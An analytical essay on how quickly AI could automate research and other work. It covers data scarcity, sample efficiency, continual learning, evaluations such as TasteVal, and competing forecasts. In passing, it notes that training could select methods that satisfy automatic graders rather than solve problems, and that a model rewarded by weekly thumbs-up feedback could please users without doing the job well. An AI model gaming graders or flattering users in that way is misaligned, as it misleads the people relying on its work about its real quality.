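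Reed's example is TSMC, the company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Suppose every employee wore a camera, explained what they were doing and answered the AI's questions. Reed suspects it would take months to collect enough data to begin, the first attempt at training wouldn't work, and researchers would need more time to learn how to use this kind of data. Delays like these could lengthen the explosion by several years.

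Reed (2026) points out in *The Goodhart Singularity* that better sample efficiency doesn't solve this problem if there is no data at all. He treats coding as the exception, because the text that programmers leave behind is the work itself rather than a description of it. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, it would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour to produce today's AI coding ability.

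His essay is mainly about skills outside AI research, such as managing a large company or winning an election, and it supports a delay in those skills better than one in AI research. TSMC is also a poor example here, because a software explosion would by definition use roughly the chips that already exist. AI researchers leave behind far more records than people in most professions, including code, experiment logs, results and internal discussions. Reed's objection is strongest for choosing research directions and managing many projects at once, because the records rarely show why someone chose one idea and dropped another.

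### Can a company record its own researchers?

AI companies have what Forethought calls "unfettered access" to the workplace where AI research happens, but no AI company has this kind of access to every law firm and hospital. If a model is bad at some research task, the company can watch it fail, build an environment for the task, write tests and ask its own researchers for help. It can also have AI think for a long time to produce a good demonstration. DeepSeek already turns its employees' failed sessions with its model into training tasks.

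Recording people at work still causes practical problems. In April 2026, Meta told its American employees that it was installing software to capture their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots for AI training (Roytburg, *Meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train AI*, 2026). It paused the programme on 22 June after sensitive data about its staff became readable by anyone at the company (The Next Web, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*, 2026). This fits Reed's prediction that the first attempt wouldn't work smoothly.

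A company with 1,000 researchers could record 250 years of work in three months. The recordings would contain many examples of debugging, launching experiments and reading graphs, but only a handful of decisions about what to try in the company's largest training runs, because those runs are so expensive. They also wouldn't show what would have happened if the company had chosen differently. A lab can repeat small experiments thousands of times, so AI can practise choosing those, but it is unclear whether that judgment would transfer to decisions about the largest runs.

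Collecting the data also needn't delay automation by as long as the collection takes. Companies can record their researchers now, while people still do much of the work and models are improving for other reasons. A year of recording that starts in 2026 delays automation only if everything else is ready before the recording finishes.

### What OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how much of this work AI already does. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents succeeded at research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

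The results vary widely by type of work. Two of the figures below come from a Russian report on OpenAI's data, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the rest come from OpenAI.

| Research task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
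| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

The 29% figure is a problem for Forethought's reply to Reed, because building environments is one of the main things AI has to do well if a company wants it to fill gaps in its own training data.

OpenAI warns in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) that part of the improvement since March may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. A success rate of 46% also leaves people with a lot of checking to do. After adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, Naam calculates in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI's agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about nine minutes.

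OpenAI's researchers said people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas by talking with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but only worked well after Codex suggested a change. According to Infobae, another had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

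### Does AI have research taste?

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one part of research taste, the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from them. They separated this from coding by having the tested model describe each experiment in words and a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, run it and report the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

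The eight tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published an unused one as an example. The researcher must choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A fixed program then trains a small model on the chosen text and measures how well the model predicts good text in all nine. Zulu has only 12 million tokens and Chinese has almost 1.5 billion, so the researcher must decide how often to repeat the scarce languages as well as which pages to throw out.

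They also recruited 24 experts, from places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, while the experts' attempts cost $9,123, including their pay.

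The multiplier for the best models had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. So the recent jump mostly shows that models now reach good results sooner, not that their final results are much better.

The models still made some mistakes that good human researchers avoid. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature, but none of the experts' submissions did either, perhaps because forty hours on one chip is too little to invent one.

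One result weakly supports the idea that AI can improve its own training examples by thinking longer. Jaffe and Sherburn required Claude Opus 5.0 to write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first, and it became 1.38 times as efficient. The confidence interval is 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be due to chance, and the attempts cost 53% more.

TasteVal doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on, and its tasks have quick, reliable scores that frontier research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made versions of four tasks in which the model didn't know how its work would be scored. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant, and the experts had worked with the scores visible, so they might also have done worse without them.

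AI agents did badly on a harder test. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes two case studies in which researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model access. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions, then dropped them after testing them on poor data. They didn't change course when their own reviews found problems, and they spent less than half of their model budget. The original authors knew that AI had written the versions they were reviewing, and they may have preferred their own approach, but that can't easily explain why the agents didn't use all their time and money.

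### Is missing data the reason?

If data coverage explained the differences at OpenAI, agents should do best at the tasks with the most examples. But they succeed at monitoring training runs 79% of the time and do much worse at writing the code that serves frontier models, even though public code is far more plentiful than public records of people monitoring training runs. Only a few companies write serving code for frontier models, and they keep most of it private, but companies keep records of their training runs private too.

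Difficulty seems to explain much of the difference better than missing data does. An agent monitoring a run has to notice when something looks wrong, while an agent writing serving code has to make it fast, correct and compatible with a large existing system. Researchers may also give agents harder jobs in fields where they already trust them. Missing data could still contribute, since an agent that had practised on thousands of tasks in OpenAI's own serving code would presumably do better than 25%. OpenAI's figures don't show how much each cause contributes.

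TasteVal is stronger evidence against a simple data shortage. Research taste is Forethought's own example of a skill with little data, and Jaffe and Sherburn think AI companies may not yet be training for it directly. Even so, the best model now designs experiments more efficiently than the best of the experts who attempted each task. This ability could have come from published papers, RL on other research tasks, or general improvement in reasoning. None of these requires many recordings of researchers choosing experiments.

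Models do worse when they can't tell whether they are succeeding. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half when it couldn't see its score, and the agents in the two case studies, which had no score, gave up on their best ideas. This fits the weakest claim about human input, that AI needs people mainly where trial and error fails. The scarce data for AI research may be reliable judgments of which unfinished ideas deserve more work. Recording researchers' keystrokes captures few such judgments, because a company often learns whether an idea was good only after months of work and a lot of computing.

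## How would better sample efficiency change the pace of progress?

A method that learns from far less data may change common office work least, because a company pays to train a model once and can then use it as often as customers want. Patel points out in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on data that a person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would be close to retirement by then, and could work on only one project at a time. Every copy of a model benefits from the same training run. Epoch AI notes that companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, while a running copy needs only a few dozen. If training takes 20,000 chips and a copy takes 40, the same chips can run 500 copies as soon as training ends.

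### How many uses pay for a skill?

Suppose a lab buys 1,000 expert-written tasks at $1,000 each and spends $2,400 on computing for each one, as Erdil and colleagues estimated. The skill costs $3.4 million. If each use saves $10, the savings cover that cost after 340,000 uses. If a better method needed only ten tasks, and computing costs fell in proportion, the total would drop to $34,000 and the break-even point to 3,400 uses.

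If 10,000 people do this task once a week and AI takes it over from all of them, training the skill pays for itself in 34 weeks with today's methods. If only 100 people do it, breaking even takes 65 years today, or 34 weeks after the hundredfold gain in sample efficiency. The gain therefore matters most for rarely used skills, but less so when each use saves a lot of money. At a saving of $1,000 per use, even today's methods would break even after 3,400 uses. Today's methods are uneconomic for skills that are both rarely used and fairly cheap to hire people for, like recognising a macrophage on one laboratory's slides.

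The $10 saving is harder to achieve than it looks, because someone has to find and redo the tasks the model failed. Redwood Research estimates that frontier models cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks where they succeed half the time. If checking takes a quarter of the time the task would take a person, and a person redoes the half that failed, the total is 78% of the original cost (3% + 25% + 50%). Saving $10 then requires a task that costs about $45 to do by hand. Better reliability would help more here than cheaper training. Running costs also recur with every use, unlike training costs, although Epoch AI notes that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly.

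A LessWrong reply to Byrnes argues that AI could rapidly automate a lot of work even if models stay 100 times less data-efficient than people. People would keep the work that costs more to automate than it costs in wages and that changes faster than a company can retrain its models.

How much work that leaves depends on the job. Patel accepts the argument for tasks that many people do in the same way, but thinks even software engineers regularly face problems very different from anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in mid-2026.

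### How long do the recordings take?

Some skills have so few practitioners that money can't buy the training data quickly. Suppose an AI system needs a million hours of recorded work to learn a skill. A thousand people working 40 hours a week could supply that in 25 weeks, but ten specialists would need about 48 years. If a better method cut the requirement to 1,000 hours, the thousand workers could supply it in an hour and the ten specialists in two and a half weeks.

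Nobody has measured how many hours of human examples an AI would need to learn most jobs, but 1,000 to 700,000 is a reasonable range. The high end comes from Forethought, which imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing cameras for four months. Forethought counts this as 300 years of experience, or about 700,000 hours at 40 hours a week. The low end is about six months of full-time work, which is how long many employers say a new employee takes to become useful.

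Some knowledge is specific to one role in one company, so there is only one person to record. Forethought expects AI to shadow that person like an apprentice. This would take 25 weeks if AI needed 1,000 hours of recordings, and 480 years if it needed a million. For such roles, AI can learn from recordings only if sample efficiency improves a lot.

### Would the method work outside the data centre?

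Forethought expects AI systems doing research to develop the better method, mostly by testing it on digital tasks. Skills that models learn in one field often transfer poorly to others, so the method might not work as well outside those tasks. Forethought answers that learning algorithms transfer much better than trained skills do. The AlphaZero algorithm can learn chess or Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go well. The Transformer was designed to process text and now also handles images, sound and robot control. A physicist can't practise medicine, but the human brain can learn either subject, even though evolution didn't select for either.

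AI companies could also test whether a learning method transfers to new tasks, which evolution never did. Forethought suggests developing a method on coding and mathematics, then checking whether it also works for learning *World of Warcraft*, specialised accounting software and a government's old computer systems. The company would add a few physical or office jobs and keep revising the method until it worked on them too.

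It considers four routes to such a method:

- A new training algorithm could learn more from each example. Forethought is unsure whether this alone would match people.
- In-context learning could improve, perhaps by letting a model keep its own internal "thoughts" in memory instead of only words.
- A model could make its own practice material from a small amount of real data.
- AI researchers could search for an approach unlike today's neural networks.

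The examples support Forethought's claim that an algorithm can be useful in many fields, but they don't show that it will be equally efficient in all of them. AlphaZero's method worked on board games, but DeepMind needed a different method and records of human games for StarCraft. The Transformer works for robots too, but robot companies still have to collect enormous amounts of video.

Reed doubts that AI researchers in a data centre could tell which learning method was best, because they would have mostly tests to judge by, whereas evolution selected on real problems. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the software fixes that automatic graders accept on the SWE-bench test. A company that uses such graders to choose between learning methods may pick the one that is best at satisfying graders.

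Reed also thinks some of the necessary information doesn't exist until people act. No simulation can reveal what customers will pay for a new product if the customers don't know themselves. He compares this to *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning for each session, and the other players make his plan useless within five minutes.

A player who learned quickly would drop the plan and adapt, and Forethought expects AI to have this ability. But even a fast learner has to wait for the result of each attempt. If a lawsuit lasts two years, and a lawyer needs the result of one before trying a better approach in the next, three attempts take six years. A more efficient learner might need only two attempts, but each would still take two years.

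Forethought guesses that AI will learn to do most of the work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion. This seems more plausible for bookkeeping, where most mistakes show up within weeks, than for running a company. The guess assumes that companies share their data with AI firms.

### Why would a company share its data?

Many companies have good reasons not to let AI firms train on their records of how they do their work. Those records may be a company's main advantage, and competitors can use a model trained on them. Companies that sell AI to businesses currently promise not to train on customers' data, because customers want that assurance.

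Forethought thinks the AI firm could pay a company enough to share its data. A model trained on one company's data can create value across a whole industry, so the AI firm could offer more than all the profits the company expects to make, perhaps in the AI firm's shares. The two could also agree that only the company may use the model trained on its data. Owners might still refuse because they like running their business or hope for a better offer, and employees may resist training their replacements. But once one company in an industry has adopted AI successfully, its competitors will find it hard to hold out.

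AI firms can also pressure customers to let models train on their work. Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026) suggests that labs may subsidise customers who agree and withhold the best models from those who refuse. A customer who agrees may then find it hard to leave, because changing supplier would be like dismissing an employee with months of experience and starting again with a new one.

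Better sample efficiency reduces the number of companies that have to agree to share data. Suppose each company in a field has 50 specialists, who together produce 2,000 hours of recordings a week. If a model needs a million hours to learn a skill, 20 companies have to pool their data to finish in 25 weeks, and pooling with competitors is what they most want to avoid. If it needs 1,000 hours, one company can supply them in half a week, so a private arrangement becomes practical and a few refusals no longer matter much.

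However, running a private model could be expensive for a small company. A chip works efficiently only when it handles many requests at once with the same weights. Patel estimates that the most efficient number for DeepSeek V3 is more than 2,400 simultaneous requests, and that serving one person with a private set of weights might be a hundred times less efficient. Large companies generate enough requests to avoid this problem, but small ones would need a cheaper method, such as storing what the model has learned about them in a small add-on to shared weights. Even a company willing to share its data may therefore have to wait until it can afford AI.

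### Longer sessions or new weights?

Companies already use AI for a lot of work, but a model loses most of what it learns in a session when the session ends. Patel estimates in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on learning on the job that labs use 30 to 50% of their computing power to run models for users, which does almost nothing to improve the models. If a model could keep what it learned, its training would continue after release, which researchers call continual learning.

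One approach is to make sessions so long they rarely have to end. If a new employee needs six months to become useful, perhaps six months of work could fit into a model's context. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation could substitute for changing the weights. This needs no new learning algorithm, and context lengths have been growing for years.

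Learning within a session takes a lot of memory. In Llama 3 70B, each token in a session takes up about 320 kilobytes, so a million tokens would need 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's weights. Training leaves an average of only 0.075 bits in the weights for each token the model reads. Newer designs compress the session's memory, but Patel thinks the memory can't keep growing for as long as a person's career.

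He also doubts that notes can replace practice. He imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each tries once and writes notes for the next on what went wrong, but no amount of notes lets the last student play well at the first attempt. thezvi replies in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that a model's notes can include millions of words, working programs and specialised tools, so it could write software that controls a robot saxophonist. This reply is strongest for office work, where much of a skill can go into a program or a checklist, and weaker for judgment that nobody can put into words.

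The other way is to put what the model learned into its weights. Patel's leading candidate is on-policy self-distillation, in which a model that has the whole session in context teaches a copy that doesn't. Suppose that after a week at the bank, the model assigns a 95% probability to italicizing a percentage, while the copy assigns 30%. The distillation formula that NVIDIA uses gives italics an advantage of about 1.15, which is positive, so training makes the copy more likely to use them. The method needs no grader, but the copy can learn only what the first model worked out during the session, including its mistakes.

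Updating weights has so far taken much more data than one user can provide. The coding tool Cursor continually improves its edit suggestions, but it learns this one skill from more than 400 million requests a day, far more than a single company's work produces in a week. Patel's more speculative suggestion is "dreaming", in which a model builds a simulation of its workplace and practises there between sessions.

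Patel sketches what this might look like at the end of 2027. A model works alongside someone for a week and gets a thumbs up or down. If the week went well, the base model learns from it and improves at similar tasks, which makes it useful enough to try slightly less similar work. This would let AI spread into new fields without a lab buying tasks for each one. But a weekly verdict contains very little information, and a model can please its user without doing the job well.

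Continual learning would also change the competition between labs. According to *8 Predictions*, Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for four months before releasing it. If models learned mainly from customers, a lab that waited that long would lose four months of experience, so labs would want to release new models sooner. Patel expects the leader's advantage to grow, because the best model would get the most work to learn from. Earlier, in December 2025, Patel had emphasised diminishing returns: the first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a great deal, but the millionth would probably see little that the others had missed. Both effects are plausible, because additional copies may add little to general consulting skill but still learn things that matter to the company they work for.

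### One breakthrough or many small gains?

Sample efficiency could improve through one discovery or through years of small gains. Even steady small gains would greatly shorten the specialists' 48 years of recording, because the amount of data that AI needs would fall while they worked. The table shows how long the recording would take if their old recordings stay useful.

| Gain in sample efficiency | 1,000 workers | Ten specialists |
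|---|---|---|
| None | 25 weeks | 48 years |
| Twofold each year | 19 weeks | 3.7 years |
| Threefold each year | 17 weeks | 2.6 years |
| Thousandfold at once | 1 hour | 2.5 weeks |

Steady gains in sample efficiency shorten the wait for the common skill by only a few weeks. Doubling efficiency every year would cut the wait for the rare skill by more than 90%, and even a gain of 20% a year would reduce it to about nine years. Nobody outside the labs knows how fast sample efficiency is improving in frontier models, and the rate could be close to zero.

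Ryan Greenblatt expects steady gains. In comments quoted by thezvi, he says that reinforcement learning could work much as people learn on the job, by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. He thinks current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each adjustment, but that both gaps are differences of degree and are shrinking. Patel also expects gradual progress. He compares continual learning with in-context learning, which GPT-3 made famous in 2020 and which labs are still improving. He thinks competitors would copy the first partial success and build on it.

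Byrnes expects much more abrupt progress. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that today's language models lack. It cites the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which Byrnes regards as one learning algorithm repeated about 100 million times. People use the cortex for farming, mathematics and flying spacecraft without having to redesign it for each job. They can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control in a few hours.

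Byrnes thinks a simple algorithm would not arrive in stages, although it could. Even early language models could do something worth paying for because they imitate human text, whereas an algorithm that has to work everything out for itself would look unimpressive until it was nearly complete. By then the hard part would be over, much as AlphaZero needed little extra work to go from the level of a skilled human to far beyond it. Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research and two calendar years, and that training from scratch might take a couple of weeks.

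The usual objection to expecting a sudden jump is that an early version would probably be useful but expensive. Someone could train a weaker system on a large cluster, or combine part of the new method with a language model, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. The brain also evolved in small steps, each of which had to help the animal that had it. That suggests its algorithm consists of several separate improvements, and researchers might need years to find them all.

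Byrnes answers that the last missing part could be the one that makes the rest work. That is possible, but Byrnes gives little evidence for a figure as low as 30 person-years. Byrnes also expects language models to play a minor role in finding the new method, comparable to that of a search engine. This looks less likely now than when Byrnes was writing, because OpenAI's models have since solved mathematical problems that no person had solved.

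A breakthrough would also be sudden if a method matched people in both data and computation. By one rough estimate, a brain performs about 3 × 10^23 operations on the way to adulthood. With such a method, a training run of 10^26 operations, which labs can already carry out, could fit more than 300 human lifetimes of learning. Its users would not have to wait for new hardware to go well beyond human level. So if progress is gradual, early methods will probably need more data than people do, or need much more computation to match them.

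### Would the savings cost computing power?

Most known ways to save data, such as averaging several models or practising in a learned simulator, use more computation. The LessWrong reply to Byrnes predicts that this will continue, because the easy improvements that save both will run out. It concludes that training human-level AI will take at least a thousand times the computing power of the best gaming graphics card.

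This matters for the break-even calculation because computing made up $2.4 million of the $3.4 million cost. If a method cut the number of tasks from 1,000 to ten but left the total computing bill unchanged, the skill would cost $2.41 million and need 241,000 uses to break even, 29% fewer than before. If the method used ten times as much computing, the skill would cost about $24 million and need 2.4 million uses. For a common task, buying more data would be much cheaper.

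Such a method would still be worthwhile where data is scarce. A company can't buy 48 years of specialists' time this year at any price, but it may be able to buy $24 million of computing. It would do this only for valuable skills, so people would keep doing rare and cheap work until computing became cheaper. Whoever had the most chips would then progress fastest. With the kind of method Byrnes expects, by contrast, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system.

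### How the forecasts differ

In mid-2025, Patel made the best-known forecasts. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices, and that by 2032 one could learn on the job as well as a person. In December 2025 he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He has since said he expects superintelligence by 2030, so his later dates have presumably moved earlier. The tax forecast looks well within reach, since the best agents already finish about 40% of OSWorld 2.0's long office tasks without mistakes.

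Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as humans do by the end of 2028. He agreed with Patel about much of the technology, but expected AI programmers to speed up research enough to bring an advance due in 2032 forward by about four years. *AI 2027* describes gradual progress, though, with a lab adding new on-the-job data every week and later every day. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin thought the limitation might last until someone discovers a "magic trick" that removes it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that methods for updating weights may be closer than most people assume. thezvi was inclined to bet on earlier dates than Patel's.

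These forecasts differ more on when sample efficiency will improve than on what effect the improvement would have. The table separates the two questions. Its entries for steady gains assume that sample efficiency at least doubles each year.

| | No gain | Steady gains | Human-level efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common office tasks | Labs buy tasks and automate them one by one | Slightly faster and cheaper | Weeks, where companies share data |
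| Rare or company-specific skills | Mostly stay with people, unless other skills transfer | Several years | Weeks to months |
| Work whose results take years | Little progress without transfer | Slow progress | Fewer cases needed, but each takes as long as before |
| Forecasts that fit best | Reed: AI companies may take over industries one at a time | Patel (2025): AI learns on the job as well as people by about 2032 | Forethought: AI can do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software explosion |
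| More abrupt forecasts | None | Kokotajlo: the same ability by the end of 2028, as AI speeds up research | Byrnes: superintelligence within two years of a new method's first impressive results |
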